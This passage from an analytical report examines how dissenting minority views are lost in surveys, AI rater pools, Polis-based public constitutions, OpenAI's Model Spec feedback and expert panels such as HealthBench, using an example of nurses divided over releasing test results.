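### Dissenters inside parties

Vaccination surveys record a fact about a person rather than an opinion held against their own group. Political polling is a closer comparison for dissent, because each party has members who disagree with most of their party.

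Polls before the 2020 US presidential election overstated Joe Biden's lead, and pollsters suspected that Trump supporters had been avoiding them. Clinton, Lapinski and Trussler (2022) examined this in *Reluctant Republicans?* using telephone polls in 12 states. The polls drew names from voter registration lists, so the researchers had some information about the people who refused as well as those who answered. Democrats were 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate than Republicans and 6 points more likely than independents, even after the researchers controlled for age, race, gender and type of area. Weighting to correct for this cut the average error on the margin of victory by 4 points.

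Sizable errors remained in critical swing states. The paper attributes them to differences within each party between people who respond and people who don't, to voter lists misclassifying people by party, or to both. The Niskanen Center's introduction to an interview with Clinton mentions only the first explanation, the one that would matter for within-group dissent. The 2020 evidence is consistent with that explanation but can't distinguish it from misclassification.

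*Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) reports an experiment in which the polling company Ipsos randomly divided 3,573 members of its US panel in half in March 2019. One half received political questions in the ordinary way, and 61% answered. The other half could choose to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and only 22% chose politics and answered.

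Because the choice of topic was given at random, both halves began with about the same mix of opinions. If the people who chose politics over movies hold different views from the people who had no choice, the difference shows which opinions go with reluctance to discuss politics. Bailey used that difference to estimate how strongly opinion affects response, and then to estimate the views of everyone who had not answered.

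| Position within the party | Ordinary weighting | Bailey's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who opposed kneeling during the national anthem | 20% | 36% |
| Republicans who did not oppose kneeling | 21% | 29% |
| Republicans who did not support the 2017 tax cuts | 36% | 52% |
| White Democrats who did not strongly disapprove of Trump | 13% | 35% |

In each case, ordinary weighting made the party look more united than Bailey's estimate does. On the tax cuts, the apparent minority of Republicans may even have been a narrow majority, though it includes people who took no side. On kneeling, he found little sign of bias in the overall population, because the errors in the two parties ran in opposite directions. A developer's overall figure could likewise be accurate even if its figures for each group understate dissent.

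These estimates assume that offering a way out discourages people on both sides of a question equally. A Democrat who dislikes the kneeling protests might answer readily if asked about them but choose to talk about sports if given the option, and if many did so, the model would overcorrect. Bailey accepts that the result could then be worse than ordinary weighting, and he treats a gap between the two methods as a reason to state the assumptions behind each. One point in his favor is the estimate of turnout, which surveys usually exaggerate. The share "absolutely certain" to vote fell from 75% under ordinary weighting to about 57%, which is closer to the usual turnout in midterm elections.

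### Weighting on the last vote

After 2020, many pollsters looked for a weighting variable more closely related to the opinion they were trying to measure. According to the polling company SSRS, some began weighting on party, using new benchmark surveys, and some asked people how they had voted in the last election. Past vote appeals to pollsters because most people vote the same way from one election to the next and officials publish the totals. If too few respondents say they voted for Trump in 2020, the pollster can give more weight to those who do.

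Soon after the 2024 election, a preliminary analysis in Good Morning America's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* found lower errors among pollsters who relied on respondents' recall of their past vote. A later report by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), found more mixed results. The task force reweighted raw data shared by polling firms. The average error in the Democrats' favor was 8.6 points without weights and 5.5 points with demographic weights. Among polls that had recorded respondents' 2020 vote, adding it to the weights brought the average error to 3.4 points. In practice, firms used past vote in many ways, the benefits were inconsistent, and some firms did equally well without it.

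The technique has some obvious weaknesses. People misremember or misreport how they voted. Matching a sample to the 2020 electorate also makes it hard to account for people who did not vote that year, and those who voted in 2024 leaned more Republican than many had expected. Published polls in 2024 still overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points on average, the third consecutive presidential election in which polls erred in that direction.

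The task force also found that polls could include the right number of people from Republican-leaning counties and still have too few Republicans among them. In the most Republican counties, polls overstated support for Democrats, and in the most Democratic counties they slightly overstated support for Republicans. Local minorities therefore looked larger than they were, whereas in Bailey's survey the minorities within parties looked smaller. Because the error can go either way, a developer can't safely correct for it by always adding a few points to the reported level of dissent.

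Estimates for single groups were also much less reliable than the totals. The polls broadly agreed that the race was close, but some had Kamala Harris 25 points ahead among Hispanic voters and others had her behind. Small samples account for part of this. Pasek and colleagues also point to differences in how firms asked questions, defined the groups and weighted the answers. A finding about "what nurses want" is also an estimate for a single group, and there is usually no election result to check it against.

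Nurses have no past vote on chatbots, so the nearest substitute would be a union ballot on a related matter, such as automated triage. If the union published the totals, a developer could ask respondents how they had voted and weight their answers to match. This would help to the extent that nurses divide along the same lines on both questions. It would still miss nurses who didn't vote in the ballot, much as pollsters missed people who hadn't voted in 2020.

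### A survey of scientists that checked

Few surveys about AI compare the people who answered with the people who didn't. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate research ideas that language models had generated from their own papers. In total, 6,749 scientists replied, or about one for every 18 preprints. The team used the ratings to train a reward model, so any bias in who replied could also affect how that model scores ideas.

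The team had started from a list of papers, so it knew something about everyone it had contacted. It found no evidence that respondents differed from nonrespondents on any characteristic it could observe. The distribution of respondents across 117 subtopics closely matched the distribution of research in the full list (correlation 0.98). The team also estimated each scientist's probability of responding and weighted each respondent by one divided by that probability. For example, a respondent of a type that answers 4% of the time would count for 25 people, and one of a type that answers 8% of the time would count for 12.5. Repeating the main analyses with these weights barely changed the results.

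This is good practice. If biologists had answered far more often than social scientists, or one subtopic had dominated the sample, the comparison would have exposed the imbalance and the weights could have corrected for it. An unbalanced sample would have been a serious problem because the published results include differences by field and seniority, such as the finding that senior social scientists were the harshest critics.

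The check can't detect a difference in attitude between two scientists whose records look alike. Two sociologists might be the same age, with similar publications and citation counts, but one is curious about AI and spends 15 minutes on the survey, while the other thinks the exercise is foolish and deletes the email. Their publication records don't reveal this difference, so the weights treat the first as a fair stand-in for the second. The angry sociologist could equally be the one who answers. A correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out either error. If dissenting nurses made up 30% of every ward and replied half as often as their colleagues, each ward's share of the replies would match its share of the nursing staff, but the survey would still report only 18% dissent.

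### From survey respondents to raters

Rater pools lose people at more points than surveys do, and there is much less evidence about those losses. Experiments with raters have mainly studied the people who take part. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks, to mark tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. They randomly gave each rater one of five screen layouts. All five groups judged the same 3,000 tweets, yet the share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across layouts, and models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions.

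That result shows that a minor design choice can change what raters say and what a model learns from them. The experiment did not compare the raters who stayed with people who never joined Prolific, turned the task down or gave up halfway, so it provides no evidence about those groups. Kern and colleagues paid raters after they completed the task, so those who left early may have had little reason to report why. Applying the survey findings to these groups is an inference, and it is stronger for some groups than for others.

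Joining a platform is the most worrying step. Nurses who have never heard of Prolific have no chance of replying, so there are no answers from them to weight. Weighting can make the nurses on the platform stand in for the rest, but that again requires the two groups to think alike. The vaccine surveys suggest that including even a few people from outside the usual pool can change an estimate. In one Axios–Ipsos wave, the 21 respondents without home internet were about 1% of the sample, and removing them raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point.

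People who do join a platform don't contribute equally. LinkedIn found that if it drew a small random sample of active members each day, someone active on ten days was about ten times as likely to be selected as someone active on one. A rating platform that offers tasks to whoever is logged in would probably favor its heaviest users in the same way. It is unknown whether heavy users dissent more or less than others.

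A warning that the next batch contains hate speech or descriptions of self-harm gives raters a chance to decline, much as the offer to discuss movies did in Bailey's experiment, where it reduced response by 39 points. The raters who decline may include people who have been targets of such language, and they might disagree with other raters about what is acceptable. People who have been targets might also be the most determined to stay and give their views. Developers should keep letting raters decline, but they can record how many do so on each kind of task. They could also randomize something harmless, such as a small bonus, to learn whether reluctant raters judge differently.

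Evidence on dropping out is more reassuring. Pew Research Center (2021) found that 22% of Trump's 2016 voters in its survey panel had stopped taking part by 2020, against 19% of people who had voted for Hillary Clinton or a third party. Demographic differences between the voters basically explained the gap, so ordinary weighting could correct most of it. But Pew's panelists were answering occasional surveys, while a rater who quits after 40 violent transcripts may be leaving because of what she has to judge. Fatigue could also make the answers of those who stay less reliable. Kern and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason that labels from the second half of some sessions looked worse.

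People almost never skipped single items in Bailey's survey. Of the roughly 1,500 people who reached the turnout question, all but 6 answered it, so nearly all of the loss had happened earlier. Rating work could easily differ, especially where raters have a skip button and are paid per item. For example, a nurse who would release a test result may skip an item in which both candidate answers withhold it. If the 30% of nurses who hold that view skip half of such items and the other 70% answer all of them, dissenters supply 15 of every 85 ratings. That is again about 18%, even though every nurse invited joined the platform, accepted the task and finished it.

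A developer that deletes skipped items before analysis can't see which questions people avoid. Keeping the skips would show this, along with a short reason where raters are willing to give one. Learning what these people think about the questions they skipped would still require asking a sample of them again.

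## Public constitutions and value surveys run by AI companies

Developers publish little about their rater pools, but two have asked the public how a model should behave and described the procedure in detail. Anthropic did this in 2023 with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, and OpenAI followed in 2025. Both released participants' answers along with their own conclusions, so outsiders can trace where in each exercise a minority view was lost.

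### Who wrote the public constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public wrote. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers depended on the company's demographic records and could not balance the sample by race. They set no quota for occupation, so the number of nurses, for example, could have varied widely.

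Participants also had to say that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without these screening questions drew more spam. The team judged that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who had heard of ChatGPT would not have both read about it and discussed it with friends or family. The screen probably kept out people with no opinion, which is useful, but it would also have kept out a nurse who had decided that the subject was hype and stopped reading about it. As with survey nonresponse, quotas on age and income can't correct for this if people like her are similar to other participants in age and income.

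### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform on which people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on one another's. This avoids a weakness of rater pools, whose members can choose only among the answers they are given. A nurse who wanted chatbots to release test results, for example, could submit that statement herself after voting on 30 others. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements as examples of suitable statements, some of them deliberately contentious.

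Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the team kept 275 after moderation. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, statements too garbled to understand and statements it considered irrelevant. Where it could, it reworded statements instead of deleting them. It counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. That is reasonable if the goal is a list of workable principles, but the team also discarded the view the statement expressed about whether safety matters more than confidentiality. For the same reason, the team would probably have removed a nurse's statement that the AI should phone the ward about an urgent result.

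Some meaning also disappeared later, when three researchers merged similar statements that had made the final selection. One participant had written that the AI should "show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion" and should stick with facts. The researchers combined this with a statement about proven facts to produce "The AI should stick with facts over opinion", which left out the concern for all.

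### Multiplying agreement across clusters

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a measure from Polis called *group-aware consensus*. Polis first places each participant on a two-dimensional map, so that people who voted alike sit close together, and then divides the map into *opinion clusters*. In this exercise it found two. A statement's score is the share of one cluster that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of the other:

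GAC = P(agree | cluster A) × P(agree | cluster B)

More clusters would add more terms to multiply. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the underlying idea the bridging hypothesis, under which a statement represents people well if distinct clusters are all likely to approve of it.

Multiplying the clusters' agreement rates makes it hard for a large cluster to outvote a small one. Suppose cluster A has 800 people and cluster B has 200, and everyone in A but only 40% of B agrees with a statement. Overall agreement is 88%, but the score is only 0.40. A statement with 86% agreement in both clusters scores 0.74. Group-aware consensus therefore ranks the second statement well above the first, even though the first would win an ordinary vote.

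The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose that number to match Anthropic's existing constitution, because they wanted to train two comparable models. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723.

| Agreement in cluster A | Agreement in cluster B | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | Right at the cut |
| 100% | 73% | 0.73 | Included |
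| 90% | 78% | 0.70 | Excluded |
| 70% | 70% | 0.49 | Excluded |

Only "agree" votes raise the score, so a pass lowers it as much as a disagreement does. A statement that 15% of each cluster opposes gets the same score as one that 15% of each cluster feels unsure about. Huang and colleagues did not analyze the passes, but they released the votes so that others could.

Most of the statements were popular, with a median score of 0.70. The team's separate polarization index had a median of 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that people largely agree about how chatbots should behave, and say it lowers the risk that subgroups will feel poorly represented and reject the principles. The index can't support the second point because it measures division on each statement separately. If one person in eight dissents from a typical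 statement, the dissenters could be largely the same people each time or different people.

The paper gives two examples of statements that failed for lack of agreement across clusters. One puts the common good above individual preferences, and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as seed statements. Leaving them out spared each cluster a principle that many of its members opposed. It also left the model with no public instruction on how to weigh individual against collective interests, so its behavior on that question comes from the rest of its training.

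### Forty nurses among a thousand people

Grouping people by their votes, as Polis does, has an advantage over grouping them by identity because it doesn't require assuming that all nurses think alike. A nurse who dissents from her profession can end up in a cluster with teachers and electricians who share her outlook. But the method protects only the clusters it finds, and those depend on the largest patterns in the votes. A disagreement among a few nurses about test results would barely change anyone's position on a map built from 275 statements.

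Suppose that 40 of the 1,002 participants (4%) were nurses, and that all of them opposed some statement. If they were spread evenly between the clusters and 89% of the other participants in each cluster agreed, agreement in each cluster would be about 85.4%. The score would be 0.73, and the statement would enter the constitution despite the nurses' opposition. If all the other participants agreed, the nurses could block the statement only if enough of them were in the same small cluster, which could have no more than 144 members even if it included all 40 nurses.

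Dissent within the profession would be even harder to see. If 30% of those nurses held the minority view, that would be 12 people. Participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most 139 per surviving statement. Five or six of those would come from nurses, including one or two from nurses in the minority. If Polis had shown statements at random, about one statement in six would have received no vote from any of the 12.

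Huang and colleagues did not break the results down by demographic group, citing privacy and a wish to avoid claiming that their participants "spoke for" particular groups. This prevents readers from misreading the exercise as a finding about what nurses want, for example, but also from using the published results to check whether a group objected to a principle. The researchers note that a demographic breakdown could help ensure that marginalized people are adequately represented.

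Running the exercise with nurses alone would produce a different problem. A product of two shares can't exceed the smaller share, which can't exceed the overall level of agreement, so any statement with less than 72.3% support fails however the nurses are clustered. If 70% of nurses wanted the chatbot to withhold test results and 30% wanted it to release them, neither position would enter the constitution. It would contain what nearly all nurses accept and would not mention test results.

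### Agreeing on a sentence

Vague statements may not have an advantage under a rule like this, even though people can agree on a vague sentence while meaning different things by it. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) found that more ambiguous statements did not win more support across clusters in four Polis datasets, one from Taiwan's debate on ride-hailing and three from an Austrian assembly on climate policy. They used language models to play people with different interests and measured how much these simulated readers disagreed about what each statement would allow. Some of the 75 principles in the finished constitution are still vague, such as those that call for the response that "has the most good qualities" or the one that is "most acceptable".

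In the one domain where they compared their measure with real people's disagreement, the correlation was only 0.48, and they did not check it against people on the Polis data. Still, they found something similar in a British experiment in which an AI system drafted statements for small groups with opposing views. When a statement was more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed with it and more were lukewarm, but the number who disagreed hardly changed, so vagueness seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents.

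The principles that survive are probably uncontroversial rather than vague. "Choose the response that is least scary" is quite clear, but people who approve of it may not have pictured every consequence. When the researchers asked the publicly trained model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the comparison model told one. Some of those who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary would surely have wanted the story. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it, and suggest asking participants to judge particular cases as well.

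The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the comparison model on all nine dimensions tested and did about as well on language and math. But on a test that compares a model's answers with Americans' survey responses, it was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. The authors think this is because the model more often refused to give an opinion. If so, a constitution that asks for impartiality can make a model's answers less representative of the people who wrote it.

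Votes on separate statements may not amount to consensus. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a civic association in a small Dutch city that gave up the Polis platform after one trial. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, saw no substantive connection between the statements Polis presented as a consensus, and he thinks people need to talk in person to reach one. Connor argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because it separates opinions from the conversations in which people form them.

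One association's trial is weak evidence, and Connor found no similar public complaints. But the platform does lack a way to reply. A nurse can vote against holding results back and submit her own statement, but she can't answer colleagues who disagree. She may never get to tell them about the patient who waited four days for good news, or hear about the one who read a diagnosis alone at midnight, so the votes can record a disagreement between people who don't know each other's reasons.

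### Reserving room for a minority

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, compare picking a few statements out of hundreds to electing a committee, with the statements as candidates. They criticize Polis's list of the statements with the most support because, if 51% of participants approve one set of statements and 49% approve another, every statement on the list can come from the first set. Polis also reports statements that distinguish each cluster of participants, but it gives no formal guarantee that the result represents everyone fairly.

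*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) offers such a guarantee. Suppose *n* people each approve as many statements as they like, and the developer will publish a list of *k* statements. A bloc of at least n/k people is large enough to deserve a place on the list. The list provides *justified representation* if, in every such bloc whose members all approve some statement in common, at least one member approves a statement on the list.

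For a list of 75 principles chosen by 1,002 people, n/k is 13.4, so 14 people would be enough to form a bloc. The 40 nurses could form one. The 12 dissenters would need two more people who agreed with them, whether nurses or not. On a list of only ten principles, a bloc would need 101 people. The protection therefore gets weaker as the list gets shorter, and the lists in announcements tend to be short.

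Suppose a developer wants five statements that summarize the views of 100 nurses. Seventy of them all approve the same five statements in favor of holding results back, and the other 30 all approve another five in favor of releasing them. If the developer takes the five statements with the most approvals, all five favor holding back. Justified representation rules out that list because the 30 nurses exceed the required group size of 20 (100 nurses divided by five statements) and approve none of the statements on it.

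Proportional approval voting, which always satisfies the condition, is one way to choose a fair list. A nurse's first approved statement on the list counts as 1, her second as 1/2, her third as 1/3, and so on. Successive statements for holding back would add 70, 35, 23.3, 17.5 and 14 points, and the first two for releasing would add 30 and 15. The five largest gains are 70, 35, 30, 23.3 and 17.5, so the list would have four statements for holding back and one for releasing, and a reader would at least learn that nurses disagree.

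The guarantee fails once there are enough bland statements to choose from. Suppose the nurses also vote on five statements that all 100 approve, such as "be respectful" and "be accurate". A list of those five satisfies justified representation, because every nurse approves something on it. It also satisfies a stronger version in which larger blocs that agree on more statements get more places. Proportional approval voting would choose exactly those five, since no other list gives the nurses more statements they approve. The dissenters are then fully represented by the theory's standard, even though the list contains nothing about test results.

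Halpern and colleagues met this difficulty in real data. Most of their 13 Polis datasets contained several statements that nearly everyone approved, which made the stronger conditions trivial to meet. They removed every statement with more than 60% approval before testing their methods, and suggest that this could also be useful in practice. Among the nurses, however, a 60% limit would also remove the majority's statements, and readers of the remaining list would conclude that nurses want results released. Publishing the near-unanimous statements under their own heading and applying the proportional rule to the rest would be safer.

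The selection method mattered on the filtered data, where choosing the most-approved statements failed a strict test of representation in 38% of the problems tested. Another experiment combined votes from two Reddit forums, one for general politics and one for conservatives. When ten comments were chosen by simple approval, about a quarter of voters liked at most one of them, compared with fewer than a tenth under a proportional method.

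*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) shows that imposing justified representation involves little trade-off when people fall into a few groups whose members mostly approve the same things. This is encouraging for a platform trying to bridge two camps, but less so for nurses, because their disagreements with one another violate that assumption.

The condition has limits even when the list contains no bland statements. It requires only one member of a bloc to approve something on the list. Aziz and colleagues considered requiring every member to approve something, but showed that for some sets of votes no list can meet that standard. The condition also guarantees nothing to dissenters who have not found a statement they all approve. And because it counts only approvals, the list can include a principle that every nurse opposes, as long as some nurses approve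 another principle on it.

A proportional list is also awkward to use as a constitution because its principles can conflict, and a model can't both withhold a result and release it. Huang and colleagues' selection removed many of the conflicts between principles, but they left the model to decide how to trade off the rest. Group-aware consensus is better for choosing rules to impose on everyone, while a proportional list is better for reporting what people think. A developer with the votes on file can produce both.

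### Agreement with a text that already exists

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published with an earlier version of the Spec, described pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The ranking survey that the company reported in August 2025 had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked the answers to 5 to 20 prompts each and explained their choices, without having to read the Spec or write rules for it. They could write in their native language, which is a good way to collect reasons from people who read English but don't write it comfortably.

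A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that the model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

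An average agreement of 80% could come from a thousand people who each disagree with the Spec on one ranking in five, or from 800 people who always agree with it and 200 who never do. In the second case, the Spec would completely fail a fifth of the participants. The average can also hide a split within one occupation. If the Spec told the chatbot to withhold test results, 30% of the nurses would disagree with it on that prompt, but those few disagreements would barely change an average taken over a thousand people and many subjects.

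The company's search for improvements also favored majorities. In one of its two procedures, a reasoning model examined where participants disagreed with the Spec, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. On the test-results prompt, a Spec that sides with the majority matches 70% of the nurses. Rewriting it for the minority would reduce that to 30%, so the procedure would reject the change. This makes sense for choosing a single default, but it can't identify cases where the chatbot should ask the patient first, or where hospitals should be able to choose, unless one of the candidate answers takes that approach.

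In the other procedure, a researcher read the rankings and explanations and proposed changes by hand. This caught at least one point that the automated procedure missed, that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. A human reader could also notice a good argument from three people. But a model then checked whether the crowd's explanations supported each proposal, and employees reviewed what remained. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants and says its interpretation may not match what they meant.

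The company concentrated on shared preferences and put off studying disagreement, but it raised the possibility of several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. Dissenting views could then shape a default instead of only being noted, although someone would still have to decide which minority views get their own.

### What four criteria leave out

Work on disagreement includes *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), which includes the criteria that participants rated or wrote for each prompt. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated each of six prewritten criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could then add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, or about 15 per prompt.

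Adding written criteria is a clear improvement on rankings alone. If a nurse ranks an answer last, the developer has to guess why unless she also writes a criterion such as "don't make the patient wait for a normal result". The full version of the dataset also keeps criteria that contradict each other, so a reader can see what people disagreed about.

It is much less informative about how many people were on each side. Only the participant who wrote in a criterion saw it, so each of these criteria has a single rating. A criterion from one nurse might have had the support of a third of the participants, or of nobody else. Each prompt also had only about 17 people, so a group making up 4% of the participants would contribute fewer than one person to a typical prompt.

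To score a model's answer against the full set, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of all the criteria that the answer meets:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

They then divide by the highest achievable total. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria only a little more weight. A criterion that 16 people rate at an average of 5 contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that only its author rates, at 10 (10 × 1 = 10). A lone dissenter therefore keeps some influence under this scoring rule, possibly too much.

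The averaging is a greater risk to dissent when several people rate the same criterion. Suppose ten nurses rate "give the result at once", and seven give it −5 while three give it +10. The average is −0.5 and the contribution is about −0.9, the same as if all ten had been nearly indifferent, so the conflict is visible only in the individual ratings.

For the core version of the dataset, a language model, with human review, rewrites and merges the criteria. For each prompt, it keeps up to four criteria with the highest average ratings that don't repeat or contradict one another. If "hold the result back" and "give the result at once" both rate highly, only one can stay. About 95% of prompts end up with four criteria.

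The published examples show that the core version omits some criteria on which participants disagreed. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in the full version, the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and under another it should include relevant Islamic context. The core version dropped both. Another prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Under some criteria the model should raise a clear moral objection, and under others it should keep a neutral tone. The core version dropped these too, so its users would not know that participants had disagreed about whether the model should object.

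Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool". In a follow-up study, they tested how well both versions predict people's preferences by asking 982 people, 297 of them new, to rank three answers to each of up to 20 prompts. They then combined everyone's rankings into one for each prompt. The full version's criteria put 75% of answer pairs in the same order as the combined ranking, and the core version's criteria did so for 76%. They conclude that the core version preserves most of the signal in the full version for these answers.

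That result can't show how much dissent the core version loses, because combining the rankings had already removed it. Suppose seven nurses prefer answer A and three prefer answer B. The combined ranking puts A first, and a set of criteria containing only the majority's reasons matches it exactly. A set that also includes the minority's reasons can at best match it equally well, and does worse if those reasons make B score higher than A.

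Checking predictions against individual raters doesn't solve the problem, because leaving the minority out can raise predictive accuracy. The researchers also ran this check, and both versions picked the preferred answer a little over 60% of the time. If raters split 70–30 between A and B, always predicting A is right 70% of the time. Predicting A for a random 70% of raters and B for the rest matches the true split but is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

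The answers in the follow-up study were also unusually similar. All three were versions of the answer the crowd had originally ranked highest, so a view the crowd had rejected might not have appeared in any of them. On the four more varied answers from the original study, the full version matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the core version on 58%. The authors warn against comparing the two studies directly, and the three-point gap is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if the core version had lost something.

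A better test would measure how well each version predicts the choices of people who ranked the answers differently from the crowd. If the full criteria did much better than the core four, the difference would give some idea of how much worse the shorter list represents dissenters. This test could be run on the original study's raw data, and Hitzig and colleagues themselves recommend reporting results for subgroups or under different weightings when a prompt divides people. They also advise against using the scores as a training target, partly because that could amplify the crowd's biases.

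In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. Anthropic has since also turned to smaller invited groups, including religious scholars. In another large public round, a company could inexpensively show each written-in criterion to some of the later participants, as Polis does with statements. This might reveal that many others support a criterion that one nurse wrote.

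## Panels of professionals and religious scholars

The public exercises recruited people as ordinary citizens, so any nurse who took part was there by chance. Developers also invite people because they are physicians, accountants or rabbis. Such a panel can tell a company things that a thousand members of the public don't know. Companies and reporters are more likely to treat it as speaking for a profession or a faith.

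### How people get onto a panel

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. Physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for its 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described how clinicians had helped change ChatGPT's replies to people who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on the chatbot. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI hired members of 44 occupations to set realistic work tasks for AI models and to compare the models' results with a human professional's work.

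Other panels group people by identity or faith. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind held focus groups for *STELA* with four historically marginalized communities in the United States. Anthropic began approaching religious thinkers in fall 2025.

| Exercise | Who took part | How they got in |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | Through OpenAI's physician network, which covers 60 countries and 26 specialties |
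| Sensitive conversations | More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, with no count for each | Through the same kind of company network |
| GDPval | At least five people per occupation | By application and screening |
| STELA | 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x, 11 African American and 12 Southeast Asian participants | Through an outside recruiter |
| Anthropic's dialogues | People from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, with no count for each | By the company's invitation |

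GDPval describes its screening in the most detail. Patwardhan and colleagues accepted about one applicant in ten. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a resume showing recognition, promotions and management responsibility. They then had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. These conditions are sensible for people judging a legal memo or a care plan, but they would probably exclude a nurse who has spent 20 years on the wards without a promotion. If ward nurses and nurse managers disagree about what patients should see, the panel will mostly represent the managers' view. The team recorded people's region and work history but no other demographic information, so it can't check for most other imbalances.

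Bergman and colleagues tried to vary age, income and place of residence within each group, but they required fluent English, which excluded some Latina/o/x and Southeast Asian Americans whose experience of a chatbot may be different.

### How often professionals agree

OpenAI checked HealthBench's automated grader by asking physicians whether particular responses met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. The HealthBench paper reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, somewhat lower than that split rate implies, presumably because it calculates agreement differently. The automated grader agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

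If 70% of nurses say no and 30% say yes, two nurses picked at random will give the same answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An agreement rate of 58% could therefore come from a profession with a large, settled minority or from people who are guessing.

About 94% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two graders, so most splits are 1–1 ties with no majority or minority. A split rate of 22.5% could mean that about 13% of physicians dissent on every case, or equally that physicians are evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. Two graders per case are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, although the second would matter much more to anyone writing a rubric.

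The HealthBench data also don't show how much of the disagreement is considered. No physician judged the same case twice, so a firm conviction can't be distinguished from a slip. Differences in general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, which rules out a large split between strict and lenient physicians. A physician could still be consistently strict about emergency referrals and relaxed about something else. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for such habits, about half of the 15.8% of variation they had attributed to the criteria was no longer attributed to them. Perhaps 8% of the variation therefore comes from physicians who consistently apply the same criterion differently, which is the closest the data come to showing considered dissent. About 82% of the variation was specific to the case, and nothing the researchers tried explained much of it.

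Physicians disagreed on 13.4% of the cases where medicine itself is uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. They disagreed on 28% of the cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. Some of these physicians were probably answering different questions, like the nurses who picture a cholesterol reading and a biopsy, and a developer could reduce such disagreements by supplying the missing facts. But the three categories together explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

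In the work on sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI describes this as fair reliability, but the figures are hard to judge without knowing how many responses the clinicians considered desirable. If each clinician had approved 80% of responses at random, two of them would have agreed 68% of the time, so 71% would be barely better than chance. If they had approved about half, chance agreement would be about 50%, and 71% would be well above it. OpenAI had also chosen difficult conversations, on which experts probably agree less than on ordinary ones.

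GDPval's graders spent more than an hour on each comparison and agreed with each other about 71% of the time. This figure counts half an agreement when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. In a follow-up, other experts from the same occupations reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human, and judged the model's work better in roughly 23% of their ratings.

### From a split to a single rubric

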